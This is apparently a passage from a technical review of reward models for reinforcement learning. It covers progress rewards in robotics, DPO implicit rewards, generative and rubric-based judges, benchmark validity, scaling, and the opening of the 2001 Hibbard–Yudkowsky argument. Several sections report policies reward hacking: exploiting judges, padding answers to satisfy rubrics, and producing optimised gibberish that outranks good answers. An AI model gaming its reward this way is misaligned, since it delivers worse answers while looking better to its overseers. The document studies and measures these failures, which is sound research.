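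Errors like this do the most harm early in training. The starting policy opened the drawer in about 10 of every 100 attempts. If a reward model gives full reward to one failure in ten, it rewards 9 failures along with those 10 successes, so almost half of the full rewards go to failed attempts.

The model also gave 2 out of 5 to an attempt that did open the drawer. Scoring successes too low mainly slows learning, because the policy gets little reward for what worked. It does more harm when failures are also scored too high. If the model sometimes gives 5 to a shut drawer and 2 to an open one, the policy may learn to leave the drawer shut.

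Rewarding DINO ranked moments within random attempts much less accurately than those within expert attempts, even on familiar tasks. An untrained policy moves almost at random, so it may learn to raise the score in ways unrelated to the task.

The harm depends partly on how the policy earns the reward. If it receives the progress score itself at every step, hovering at 0.9 for 50 steps earns 45 points, while finishing after ten steps earns at most 10 if the attempt then ends. Krack and colleagues avoided this by using the score to shape a success signal, as FLORA does, so a robot that gains reward by moving into an overrated position loses it on leaving. With this reward, policies learned several tasks they could not learn from the success signal alone. However, the guarantee that shaping preserves the best policy doesn't strictly apply, because a camera image may not show the whole scene.

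Yong and colleagues reward a policy only when the progress estimate rises above its previous maximum. This prevents the policy from being rewarded twice for the same progress, but one false peak can block later rewards. Suppose the progress estimates are 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2, because the model briefly misidentified another object as the laptop. The policy receives 0.8 for the mistake and then nothing until the estimate exceeds 0.9. Yong and colleagues therefore compare each estimate with the median of its neighbours, here 0.15, and discard it if it is much higher. This removes brief peaks, but a mistake that lasts for most of the comparison window also raises the median, so the false estimates are not discarded.

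They also stopped using the vision-language model after 200,000 steps, less than 1% of the longest training runs, mainly to avoid the computation of querying it at every step. Stopping early also gives the policy little time to exploit the model's errors.

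## Rewards read from probabilities or written verdicts, from 2023

A score head adds a new output to a language model, but the model already outputs probabilities for possible next tokens. Since 2023, researchers have used these probabilities as rewards and have also trained models to write a verdict in words.

### A reward model inside the policy

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the exact solution for training under a KL penalty, in which the best policy π is the reference policy π₀ times exp(r/β), divided by a constant Z. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

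r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z.

Z is a sum over every possible answer, which is far too many to compute. But Z is the same for all answers to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so it cancels:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − β log(π(B)/π₀(B))).

The quantity β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) is the implicit reward. It is positive for answers that training has made more likely and negative for those it has made less likely. DPO puts this reward into the usual loss and adjusts π itself to fit the labels. Suppose the reference policy gives answer A a probability of 10% and answer B 20%, and training swaps these probabilities. At β = 0.5 the implicit rewards are 0.35 and −0.35, so the predicted probability that people prefer A is 67%.

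Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, this form can represent any reward function up to a constant for each prompt, which doesn't affect how responses to that prompt compare. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as reinforcement learning with PPO on summaries and single-turn dialogue, and it was much simpler to run. Later experiments on Reddit summaries showed that DPO doesn't prevent overoptimisation.

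A trained DPO model is also a reward model, since anyone who has the reference policy can score a new answer by comparing its probabilities under the two models.

### Sensitivity to wording

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested how well such scores carry over to new data. They made two reward models from each of six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, one with a score head and one that used the implicit reward. They trained both on the same preference pairs with the same loss, so the two differed only in how they computed the reward. The table gives average accuracy, where guessing would score 50%.

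| Training data | Test data | Score head | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same kind as in training | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Same answers, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same kind as in training | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another test | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

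The implicit rewards did worse than the score heads when the wording changed. After training on mathematics, their accuracy dropped almost to chance on another set of mathematics answers, where the score heads were nearly perfect. But the implicit rewards did better when the subject changed from chat to mathematics and code, so the score heads' advantage doesn't extend to every kind of unfamiliar data. Razin and colleagues left the reason for this exception to later work.

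In a smaller experiment, they wrote four answers agreeing with a statement and four disagreeing with it, and trained the models to prefer agreement. On paraphrases of these answers, the score heads were right every time and the implicit rewards only about 2% of the time. That is far below chance, so training had lowered the implicit reward of paraphrased agreement relative to paraphrased disagreement.

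Their explanation is that implicit rewards depend on particular tokens. Suppose "Yes" is labelled better than "No" in the training data, and the model is then tested on "Certainly" against "Never". If the representations stay fixed, the loss for the training pair depends only on the output weights for "Yes" and "No", so training changes only those weights. The probabilities of "Certainly" and "Never" still change, because all the probabilities must sum to 1, but both change by the same factor. The implicit rewards of the two words therefore stay equal, and accuracy on such unseen words stays at 50%.

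When a score head learns from the same pair, its weights shift towards the representation of "Yes" and away from that of "No". If pretraining has placed "Certainly" near "Yes" and "Never" near "No", the head also scores "Certainly" above "Never".

In longer answers, implicit rewards can do worse than chance. Raising the probability of one token takes probability from its alternatives, and the most likely alternatives often have a similar meaning. A training step can therefore lower the reward of an answer that means the same as the chosen one but shares few of its tokens. Razin and colleagues derived this for fixed representations. In their experiments they trained the whole network, and the results still matched the predictions.

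Razin and colleagues proved that an implicit reward model can learn to recognise correct answers without learning to generate them. Other researchers had suggested that it must learn both, which would make its task harder. At β = 0.1, the model can score correct answers 1 point above wrong ones by making them exp(10), or about 22,000, times as likely as they were under the reference policy. If the reference policy gives a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, the new policy would still give one only about once in 45 million.

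They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. These are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward model distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for the score head, but it never generated a correct route. This is strong evidence against the rival explanation, though causes other than token dependence may also contribute to the gap.

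### A verdict in one token

The weakness comes from using the probability of the answer's own words. A generative reward model instead has a language model judge the answer and takes the reward from its verdict. In one simple version, the reward is the probability the model gives the token "Yes" when asked whether the answer is good. Razin and colleagues found that their main conclusions about score heads also held for this version.

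In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) used a model that reads a request and two answers, then outputs A or B to indicate which is better. To score a single answer, GRAM generates another for comparison and judges the pair in both orders, because language models often favour one position. If the model gives the answer a probability of 0.8 of being better when it comes first and 0.6 when it comes second, its reward is the average, 0.7.

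Before using any preference labels, Wang and colleagues trained the model to write two answers to each prompt, to familiarise it with the range of possible answers. They then trained it on labelled pairs using label smoothing, with a target of 90% for the preferred answer instead of 100%. This adds 0.1 times the score gap to the Bradley–Terry loss. The loss is then lowest at a gap of 2.2, so training stops pushing the two scores apart at that point.

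The table compares GRAM with an ordinary score head and a plain generative model, all built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama and trained on the same preference data.

| Test | Score head | Plain generative | GRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unified-Feedback (same source as the training data) | 69.3% | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| RewardBench | 74.1% | 80.0% | 85.1% |
| HHH-Alignment (helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness) | 76.0% | 80.3% | 85.4% |

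The plain generative model was less accurate than the score head on familiar data and more accurate on the two unfamiliar tests. There were exceptions within those tests, such as the harmlessness questions with a 3-billion-parameter Llama, where the score head was right on 79.8% and the plain generative model on 75.5%. The generative models were given both answers together, while the score head rated each alone, so some of their advantage may come from comparing answers directly.

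GRAM was also more robust to best-of-n sampling. Judged by a separate reward model, the answers chosen by the other reward models got worse once n passed about 54, while GRAM's did not, up to the limit of 244. This is mild optimisation compared with Gao and colleagues' experiments, which used tens of thousands of answers.

### Reasoning before the verdict

A generative reward model can also write out its reasoning before giving a verdict, for instance by checking each step of a calculation. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with an ordinary score head and with its own method, LatentRM, which combines the two. In LatentRM, a language model writes a set of criteria, an evaluation of each answer and a score from 0 to 10. A second network reads all of this and applies a score head just before each written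 score. The second network learns from the preference labels, and the language model is rewarded for reasoning that leads the second network to give the correct ranking a higher probability.

All three reward models started from the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. The first row of the table gives rank correlations and the others give accuracy.

| Test | Score head | Written scores | LatentRM |
|---|---|---|---|
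| Same kind of data as in training | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| RM-Bench | 75.7% | 81.3% | 82.8% |
| RM-Bench Hard | 61.6% | 75.9% | 81.3% |
| PPE Correctness (right and wrong answers) | 65.8% | 64.0% | 72.1% |
| Instruction-following part of PPE | 64.1% | 52.3% | 55.4% |

Reasoning helped most on RM-Bench Hard, where the better answer has the less attractive style. On PPE Correctness, the model with written scores did slightly worse than the score head. It scored exactly 50% on the programming questions, down from 67.2% before its training. On instruction following, the score head beat both models that reasoned.

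Written numbers seem to be part of the problem. Lee and colleagues trained a score head on the same text that the generative model received as input when writing its scores, and the score head ranked answers considerably better than the written scores did. The reasoning therefore contains useful information that the written score loses.

They also trained a policy against each reward model for 100 steps and had a larger Qwen model compare the results, correcting for length. The policy trained with LatentRM beat the one trained with the score head 58.5% of the time and the one trained with written scores 51.5% of the time, the latter close to a tie. It beat the starting policy slightly less often than it beat the score-head policy, 56.9% of the time, so training against the score head may have made the policy slightly worse than no training. Each result comes from a single run.

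Training a model to judge one subject can make it worse at judging another. Su, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *RM-OPD*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to reason about which of two mathematics answers was better. Its accuracy on the mathematics part of RewardBench rose from 86.6% to 96.4%, but its accuracy on the safety part fell from 71.9% to 68.9%. Training on a mixture of subjects avoided that loss, but the resulting model scored below specialist models on most tests. Su and colleagues attribute this gap partly to conflict between the subjects and partly to a reward that checks only the verdict, so faulty reasoning that reaches the right choice is fully rewarded.

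RM-OPD trains separate judges for mathematics, code and safety, then uses them to teach a single student model. The student writes a judgement, and the judge for that subject scores each token by whether it was more or less likely to write that token than the student was, so the student gets feedback on its reasoning as well as its verdict. On RewardBench 2, the student averaged 74.7% on mathematics and safety, 6.1 points more than a model trained on the mixture.

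Outside these three subjects, the gains were smaller and less consistent. On chat questions, RM-OPD scored 61.0%, compared with 59.4% for the untrained model and 58.1% for training on the mixture. On creative writing, it scored 5.3 points higher than training on the mixture when choosing the best of several texts, but 2.8 points lower when comparing pairs. The main comparisons in *RM-OPD* include no score heads, so they don't show whether a score head would have done better on the new subjects.

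### Measuring the reward while the policy changes

Most of these results measure accuracy on stored answers, and written reasoning may not stop a policy from exploiting the judge during training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, describes experiments in which policies exploited non-reasoning judges of every size. Policies trained with reasoning judges instead found answers that also fooled the gold judge, and won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing test.

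Mathematics allows a more reliable check, because an answer key can replace the gold judge. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* used a judge with 26 billion parameters that reads an answer once, without writing anything, and estimates the probability that its final result is correct. An extra output layer, trained to make decisions in general, gives this probability. The method averages the probability over both orders of the options "correct" and "incorrect", then adjusts the average with two constants fitted to 1,024 labelled answers from other models, so that about 80% of answers given a reward of 0.8 should be right.

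The baseline judge used the same base model and the same correction, but its probability came from the ordinary next-token output. Each judge supplied the reward for training a 1.7-billion-parameter policy. On the answers produced in training, the typical gap between stated probability and actual accuracy was 0.074 for the decision judge and 0.141 for the baseline. The table gives the policies' accuracy on new mathematics problems after 100 training steps.

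| Source of the reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 72.2% |
| Random numbers | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge | 75.5% |
| Decision judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The decision judge did as well as the answer key without having access to it. Its error was half that of the ordinary judge, but its lead over that judge was only 1.3 points, which is within the noise of a single run.

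The training algorithm explains much of this. The policy generated eight answers to each problem, and GRPO made those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. In 57% of the groups, all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong, so even a perfect judge of correctness could not have favored one over another. The decision judge's advantage mattered only in the remaining groups. In groups with exactly one correct answer, for example, it gave that answer the highest reward 59.3% of the time, compared with 52.3% for the ordinary judge.

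The probabilities were less reliable on hard problems. When training used only problems that the starting policy mostly failed, the decision judge's average estimate was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. The reward in this run also included partial credit for correct steps. Right answers earned 0.73 on average and wrong ones 0.41, compared with 1 and 0 under the answer key. The policy reached 74.1%, compared with 75.3% for one trained on the same problems with the answer key.

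Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model, which uses a score head and was trained on 26 million preference pairs, still did better than the decision judge on some stored data. It chose the better answer in 95.1% of cases on RM-Bench, compared with the judge's 89.1%, and in 89.4% on RewardBench 2, compared with 85.2%. It was worse at estimating whether a single answer was correct. The experiment did not train a policy against Skywork's model, so it did not test which would be the better reward. It trained only one small policy, with a much larger judge, so its results may partly reflect a strong model teaching a weak one.

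### What a rubric leaves out

Many requests have no answer key. For these, developers can write a rubric, a list of criteria for each prompt, and have a language model check the answer against each criterion. According to *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, the Chinese developer DeepSeek did this for its V4 model, replacing score heads with a generative reward model guided by rubrics. The reward is the weight of the criteria that the answer meets, divided by the weight of all the criteria.

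For example, a rubric for a question about a child's fever might give 4 points for stating the right dose of paracetamol, 3 for listing warning signs, 2 for advising a call to the doctor and 1 for not recommending aspirin, which can be dangerous for children. A short, correct answer that covers only the dose earns 4 + 1 = 5 of the 10 points, or a reward of 0.5. A long answer that covers everything but also recommends aspirin earns 0.9.

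Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated errors in applying a rubric from flaws in the rubric. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions, using either a weak checker (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then checked the same answers against the same rubrics.

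With the weak checker, the policy received increasingly undeserved credit. In medicine, the share of newly credited criteria that all three leading models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. The weak checker's typical errors were accepting answers that met only half of a two-part criterion or only implied a required statement. With the stronger checker, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

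But a stronger checker did not fix the rubric's flaws. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three leading models to compare the medical policy trained with the stronger checker with the original model. The models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for concision.

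The likely reason is that rubrics mostly reward answers for including things. In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that an answer could meet by including, for example, a fact, a disclaimer or a certain format. Only 8.6% went to checking that statements were true or that something unwanted was absent. Listing every way an answer could be wrong or padded is much harder than listing what it should mention. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers also became longer and contained more false claims.

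This evidence is correlational, since Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a policy on a rebalanced rubric. They also ran each training set-up only once, and the judges of overall quality were models, not doctors. Still, the same three models gave both verdicts, so a difference in the judges' ability can't explain the reversal.

The study also tested a warning sign that needs no outside judge. It measures how likely the policy, without seeing the rubric, is to write the answers it gives when the rubric is in its prompt. With the weak checker, this likelihood stopped rising at about the point where the leading models' rubric scores peaked, so developers could use it to decide when to stop training. But because it depends on the same rubric, it is unlikely to reveal what the rubric omits.

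Rubrics can still be useful as rewards. *Checking the Checkers* cites a checklist-based judge that was less accurate than specialised reward models on RewardBench but trained better policies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tries to make rubrics harder to exploit by removing a random selection of criteria at each training step. It scores all answers to a prompt against the same shortened list, but the list changes between steps, so a fixed template gets a high reward less reliably. In the fever example, this could stop a policy from reciting the same warning signs every time, but it would not penalise a false statement that no criterion covers.

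## Whether larger reward models generalise better, and how this is tested

Gao and colleagues found in 2022 that larger proxy reward models led to better policies, but their largest proxy had only 3 billion parameters and learned from another model's scores. Later researchers trained much larger reward models on human choices and tested them on unfamiliar data. Greater size improved some kinds of judgement much more than others.

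### Forum votes and three kinds of test

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on votes from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They paired answers to the same question and treated the one with more net upvotes as preferred, which gave them about 15 million pairs without hiring labellers. In a trial with 800,000 pairs from each of three sites, training on Stack Exchange gave a score of 84.4% on RewardBench, compared with 77.0% for Reddit and 69.0% for Quora. Training on Stack Exchange's mathematics board alone gave 83.3%, so much of what the model learned from votes carried over to other subjects.

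During training, they measured the Bradley–Terry loss on 12 test sets from other sources.

| Kind of test | 1.5B | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, such as a false fact or a fluent but irrelevant answer | Falls steadily | Falls steadily | Falls steadily |
| Right and wrong answers in mathematics, code and science | No improvement on any set | Falls slightly on two sets, rises on some harder ones | Falls on all sets |
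| Subjective choices by users, trained annotators or GPT-4 | No clear fall | No clear fall | No clear fall |

Where the loss fell steadily, it followed a power law, so each doubling of the data lowered it by about the same proportion. The second row makes sense, because a reward model can hardly identify the right answer to a graduate-level science question if the language model it is built on has too little scientific knowledge. The experiment tested only three sizes, all from the Qwen2.5 family, so it can't show where between 7 and 72 billion parameters this ability appears.

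The third row is harder to explain, but Wang and colleagues mainly suspect that style is responsible. Early in training, the reward models were right on 82% of the pairs where voters preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% of those where voters preferred the shorter one. Accuracy then stayed about the same when the longer answer was preferred and rose when the shorter one was. With more parameters and more data, the models relied less on length and formatting, which lowers their score on a test whose judges favour long, formatted answers.

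To check this, the researchers predicted each choice from the differences in reward, length, lists, headings and bold type. With this correction, the 72-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion-parameter one, except on GPT-4's choices, but the loss still didn't fall with more training data. The loss had also not fallen on HelpSteer2, where trained annotators followed written guidelines, and the correction made little difference there. Style is therefore at most part of the explanation.

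Disagreement between judges is another possible explanation, since it limits how well any model can predict their choices. This explanation fits the flat curves better than the few that rose.

The test judges may also have different standards from Stack Exchange voters. Wang and colleagues used the reward models to pick the best of 256 answers and had two automatic judges rate the results. For the 72-billion-parameter model's picks, ratings from the judge instructed to look for concise answers improved until about 10 million training pairs, while ratings from the judge told only to choose the better output peaked at 0.6 million. If this difference in standards is the main cause, a larger model trained on the same votes will only predict Stack Exchange voters' preferences more precisely.

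Training on forum votes still helps when a model is later fine-tuned on ordinary preference data. When the researchers fine-tuned the largest model on 7,000 HelpSteer2 pairs, earlier training on votes raised its accuracy at judging mathematics answers from 69.9% to 77.2%. With 800,000 pairs from another dataset, accuracy rose less, from 79.4% to 83.0%. Accuracy at predicting users' choices rose by only 1.9 and 0.8 percentage points, respectively.

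### Learning to tell policies apart

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, pretrained a reward model without any human judgements. Their method, POLAR, teaches a network to recognise whether the same language model wrote two texts:

1. A program picks an opening passage and two language models from a pool of 184, which includes 78 snapshots of one model during its training.
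2. The first model writes two continuations, A₁ and A₂, and the second writes one, B.
3. The network reads the opening, A₁ as a reference, and either A₂ or B, and returns a score.
4. Training minimises −log σ(r(A₁, A₂) − r(A₁, B)), which raises the score of the continuation by the same author.

The idea comes from the formula for DPO's implicit reward, β log(π/π₀) plus a constant. In this formula, the reward measures how a desired policy differs from the starting one, so a network that can detect differences between policies has learned part of what a reward model needs. A second stage teaches it which policy is better, using 150,000 prompts, each with three answers that people ranked. The best answer becomes the reference, and the network learns to score the second-best above the worst.

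Dou and colleagues trained five models with 50 million to 1 billion parameters and found that the pretraining loss L fell with the number of parameters N as

L = 0.9 × N^(−0.0425).

The curve fits closely (R² of 0.989), and a similar law, with an exponent of −0.0342, relates the loss to computing power. The loss falls slowly, by 9% for each tenfold increase in parameters, so halving it would take about 12 million times as many. The loss also measures only how well the network tells policies apart, so its judgements of quality may not improve at the same rate.

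In the preference test, the researchers gave POLAR the best of three answers as a reference and checked whether it ranked the other two correctly. The table compares the 1.8-billion-parameter version with two larger conventional reward models. For each of the larger models, the table gives the higher of two results, one with the reference in the prompt and one without.

| Subject | POLAR 1.8B | Skywork 27B | InternLM2 20B |
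|---|---|---|---|
| Science and mathematics | 79.8% | 54.8% | 60.7% |
| Creative writing | 85.5% | 60.5% | 60.5% |
| Chat | 75.1% | 72.3% | 69.5% |
| Harmlessness | 74.2% | 76.1% | 66.8% |
| Role playing | 70.6% | 70.6% | 75.0% |
| All subjects | 74.0% | 72.4% | 66.7% |

POLAR leads Skywork by a very large margin in two subjects but by only 1.6 points overall, though it has a fifteenth of Skywork's parameters. The test also partly resembles the fine-tuning data. Dou and colleagues removed overlapping prompts, but some test questions came from the same kind of user queries.

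Reinforcement learning gave stronger evidence. Across 20 benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 47.4% before training, 49.6% after training with a fine-tuned WorldPM 72B as the reward model, and 56.3% with POLAR 7B. However, POLAR had a reference answer from a leading model for every training prompt. To separate the effects, the researchers trained another policy, InternLM3 8B, with different versions of POLAR 7B.

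| Training method | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 56.5% |
| Imitating the reference answers | 56.4% |
| Conventional reward model | 59.7% |
| Reward model with references, no POLAR pretraining | 60.8% |
| Full POLAR | 63.2% |

Pretraining thus accounts for 2.4 of the 6.7 points gained. The need for references is a real drawback, and it can lead to low scores for good answers that differ from the reference. When the question was how many times "r" appears in "strawberry", an answer identical to the reference scored 0.7 and a reworded correct answer scored −1.3. A correct answer that first spelled out the word scored −6.5, closer to a wrong answer (−9.9) than to the reference.

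### Where more parameters stop helping

POLAR's two sizes did about equally well on preference tests, but policies trained with the larger one scored 0.6 to 3.6 points higher. Preference tests can therefore miss a benefit of size that appears in training. Raychev and colleagues also found that larger judges produced better policies, even when the judge was larger than the 4-billion-parameter policy. The gains were steadiest for judges that gave only a verdict. Among judges that reasoned first, the 8-billion-parameter model led to a slightly higher peak rating than the 14-billion-parameter model (1,507 compared with 1,451).

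Other comparisons found little benefit above 8 billion parameters. *SoliReward* (2025), which trained reward models for generated video, found that most of the improvement came between 1 and 8 billion parameters. At 14 billion, the gap between the scores of good and bad videos shrank on unfamiliar data, possibly because the larger model overfitted a limited dataset. *RMGAP* (2026) tested how well reward models adapt to diverse preferences. A general Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters chose correctly in 69.8% of pairs, compared with 70.0% for an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model with a score head. The larger model was also much less consistent in its rankings.

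More data has limits too, since Aouad and colleagues found steeply diminishing returns from extra comparisons once a policy is optimised against the reward.

### RewardBench and the results after training

The most direct test is to train a policy with every candidate reward model, but that takes a lot of compute, so developers use benchmarks. The first widely used one, Ai2's *RewardBench*, appeared in 2024. Each item is a prompt with a chosen and a rejected answer, and a reward model gets it right if it scores the chosen answer higher. The four categories are chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. Many of the pairs differ in a subtle but checkable way, such as a bug in a program or a false fact.

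Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tested whether reward models' benchmark scores predict the quality of the trained policy. They took nine popular reward models that scored well on RewardBench and used each to train a copy of Llama 3.1 8B. Llama first generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, they paired the answer a reward model scored highest with a rejected answer from the other 15, then trained that reward model's copy of Llama on the pairs using DPO. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chat models, then cast 12,190 votes on the trained copies' answers.

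The trained copies received ratings between 1,172 and 1,216, compared with 1,178 for the original Llama. Four of the nine rated slightly below the original, though within the margin of error. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-rated copy. Among these reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce lower-rated copies.

All nine reward models were near the top of RewardBench and differed little, so the benchmark may still have been able to separate good models from bad ones. But it could no longer help a developer choose among the leaders, possibly because developers had tuned their models to it.

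Frick and colleagues found that accuracy on ordinary users' choices was a better guide, with a correlation of 0.77. Accuracy in a reward model's weakest categories was slightly better, at about 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one subject, even if average accuracy is high. These figures are uncertain because the researchers compared many measures on only nine models. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.77 correlation runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. They also used only DPO and one starting policy.

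### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder benchmark of 1,865 prompts. About 70% are unpublished questions from real users, which reduces the risk that a reward model was trained on them. The benchmark covers six subjects: factual accuracy, precise instructions (such as avoiding the letter "u"), mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and ties.

In every category except ties, the reward model has to score one good answer above three bad ones, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time, compared with 50% when there are only two answers. If a model ranks each pair correctly 80% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all three comparisons right 51% of the time. The ties category uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one. The gap between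 the two groups should also be larger than the differences among right answers, because otherwise a policy might learn to always answer "red".

The table gives the top five average scores in a later version of the paper. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

| Reward model | Average | Precise instructions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | 84.1 | 66.3 | 77.6 |
| LMUnit, Qwen 72B | 82.1 | 54.4 | 72.7 |
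| LMUnit, Llama 70B | 80.5 | 48.8 | 71.6 |
| PGRM (Databricks) | 80.0 | 50.6 | 74.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 |

Larger reward models do better when they are trained the same way. The best Llama-based reward models that Malik and colleagues trained scored 72.8 with 8 billion parameters and 76.1 with 70 billion. But Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model beat both, so differences in data and training can matter more than a nearly ninefold difference in size. The base model also matters. In mathematics, reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen did better than those built on a 70-billion-parameter Llama.

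Malik and colleagues then checked the benchmark against two uses of a reward model. One was best-of-n selection, in which each of 113 reward models chose from the same 16 answers to each prompt, across seven tests of mathematics, code, knowledge and other skills. Benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers. With 113 models, this is much stronger evidence than a comparison of nine.

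In the reinforcement learning experiments, a policy was trained with PPO against each of 17 reward models. Low benchmark scores identified the weakest reward models, but models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies, and some of the highest-scoring models produced clearly worse ones. On other benchmarks too, scores correlated well with best-of-n results but only weakly with reinforcement learning results.

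One reason is that accuracy ignores the size of the gaps between scores, which matters under a KL penalty. A reward model that ranks every answer correctly but scores the best only 0.01 above the rest has perfect accuracy, yet training with a KL coefficient of β = 0.5 raises the best answer's odds by only 2%. Malik and colleagues cite work by Razin and colleagues showing that training is affected by both a reward model's accuracy and the spread of its scores on the policy's answers.

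### Why the reward model should resemble the policy

The model from which the reward model started mattered most. The policy was an early version of Tülu 3, which Ai2 trained from Meta's Llama 3.1 base model. Reward models that started from Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1 often scored well on RewardBench 2 but gave worse results when used to train Tülu. Changing the KL penalty did not remove the gap. Both chat models come from the same base model, and all 17 reward models split text into tokens the same way, so the difference must come from training after the base model.

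Malik and colleagues did not isolate the cause. A reward model that starts from the policy, or from a closely related model, plausibly already represents text in the policy's style well, so fewer of the policy's answers are out of distribution. In the best-of-n test, the benchmark predicted the results even though Tülu also wrote those answers. The problem therefore seems to arise as training moves the policy towards answers it rarely gave before.

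Reward models trained only on Skywork's preference data also did worse when the policy was trained on Tülu's prompts. The same kind of prompt shift made training unstable in *Nemotron-Cascade*. Initialising the reward model and the policy from the same model may have a drawback, because a reward model that inherits the policy's biases is less likely to correct them.

### Preferences that differ between people

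In the benchmarks so far, one answer counts as better for everyone. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead has 2,830 pairs of answers, each built around criteria that matter to one particular user. For each pair, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met the user's criteria and another that avoided them. Human raters scored the first kind about 4.9 out of 5 for fit to the user, and the second about 1.5.

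Gemini 3 Flash was the most accurate model, at 72% to 76% depending on the subject. More parameters didn't reliably help, and the 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model did worse than the 7-billion-parameter one in all three subjects. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model, the leader on RewardBench 2, scored between 67% and 72%.

In the main test, the reward models saw no information about the user, so they can't have succeeded by adapting to that person. They may have succeeded because some personal criteria overlap with what most people want, and because the rejected answers were somewhat worse in general. The rejected answers had helpfulness ratings of 4.3 to 4.6, compared with 4.9 to 5.0 for the chosen ones. When Ma and colleagues added the user's past questions to the prompt, accuracy fell, because ordinary reward models have not learned to use such information. When a separate model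 first turned this history into a list of likely criteria, accuracy returned to its original level and often exceeded it.

There is only thin evidence for the claim that the benchmark predicts results after optimisation well. Across six reward models, its rank correlation was 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results. With so few models, a correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Two earlier personalisation benchmarks did worse, with correlations between 0.03 and 0.14.

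### What a ranking establishes

A high rank on RewardBench 2 is good evidence that a reward model can pick the best of a few ordinary answers, and a very low rank is a good reason not to train a policy with that model. Among decent reward models, rank is a poor guide to which will produce the best policy, and it doesn't show how well any of them fits a particular user.

A good benchmark result does not show that a reward model's scores hold up under strong optimisation, because the test answers come from models that were not optimised to raise that reward model's score. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) found that the top-ranked Skywork model scored optimised nonsense above good answers from GPT-5. Finding such failures requires searching for answers that the particular reward model scores too highly, as in adversarial training.

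For reinforcement learning, Malik and colleagues advise developers to reuse the leading reward model's data and training settings instead of the model itself. Developers can apply these to a reward model that starts from their own policy, then test that reward model by training with it.

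## The argument since 2001 over whether a network can learn what people value

Benchmarks test reward models on answers from existing systems. An older argument is about what would happen if a far more capable system optimised a learned reward. It began with a proposal by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, before anyone had trained a deep reward network.

### Happy faces

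Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, doubted that laws like those in Isaac Asimov's robot stories could control a very intelligent machine. Laws are always ambiguous, and he worried about a "super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He proposed instead that simple machines first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what these machines had learned into more powerful machines as their basic values, so that human happiness rewarded them and unhappiness penalised them. In current terms, the first stage trains a reward model and the second trains a policy against it.

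Hibbard warned against reducing these values to a single number, such as average happiness. If three people have happiness levels of 8, 8 and 2, the average is 6, and it rises to 8 if the unhappy person dies. He wanted machines to value each person separately, as a mother values each of her children.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used the proposal as an example of technical failure in a draft book chapter in 2006. He set out his objection most fully in *Magical Categories* (Yudkowsky, 2008). It has five premises:

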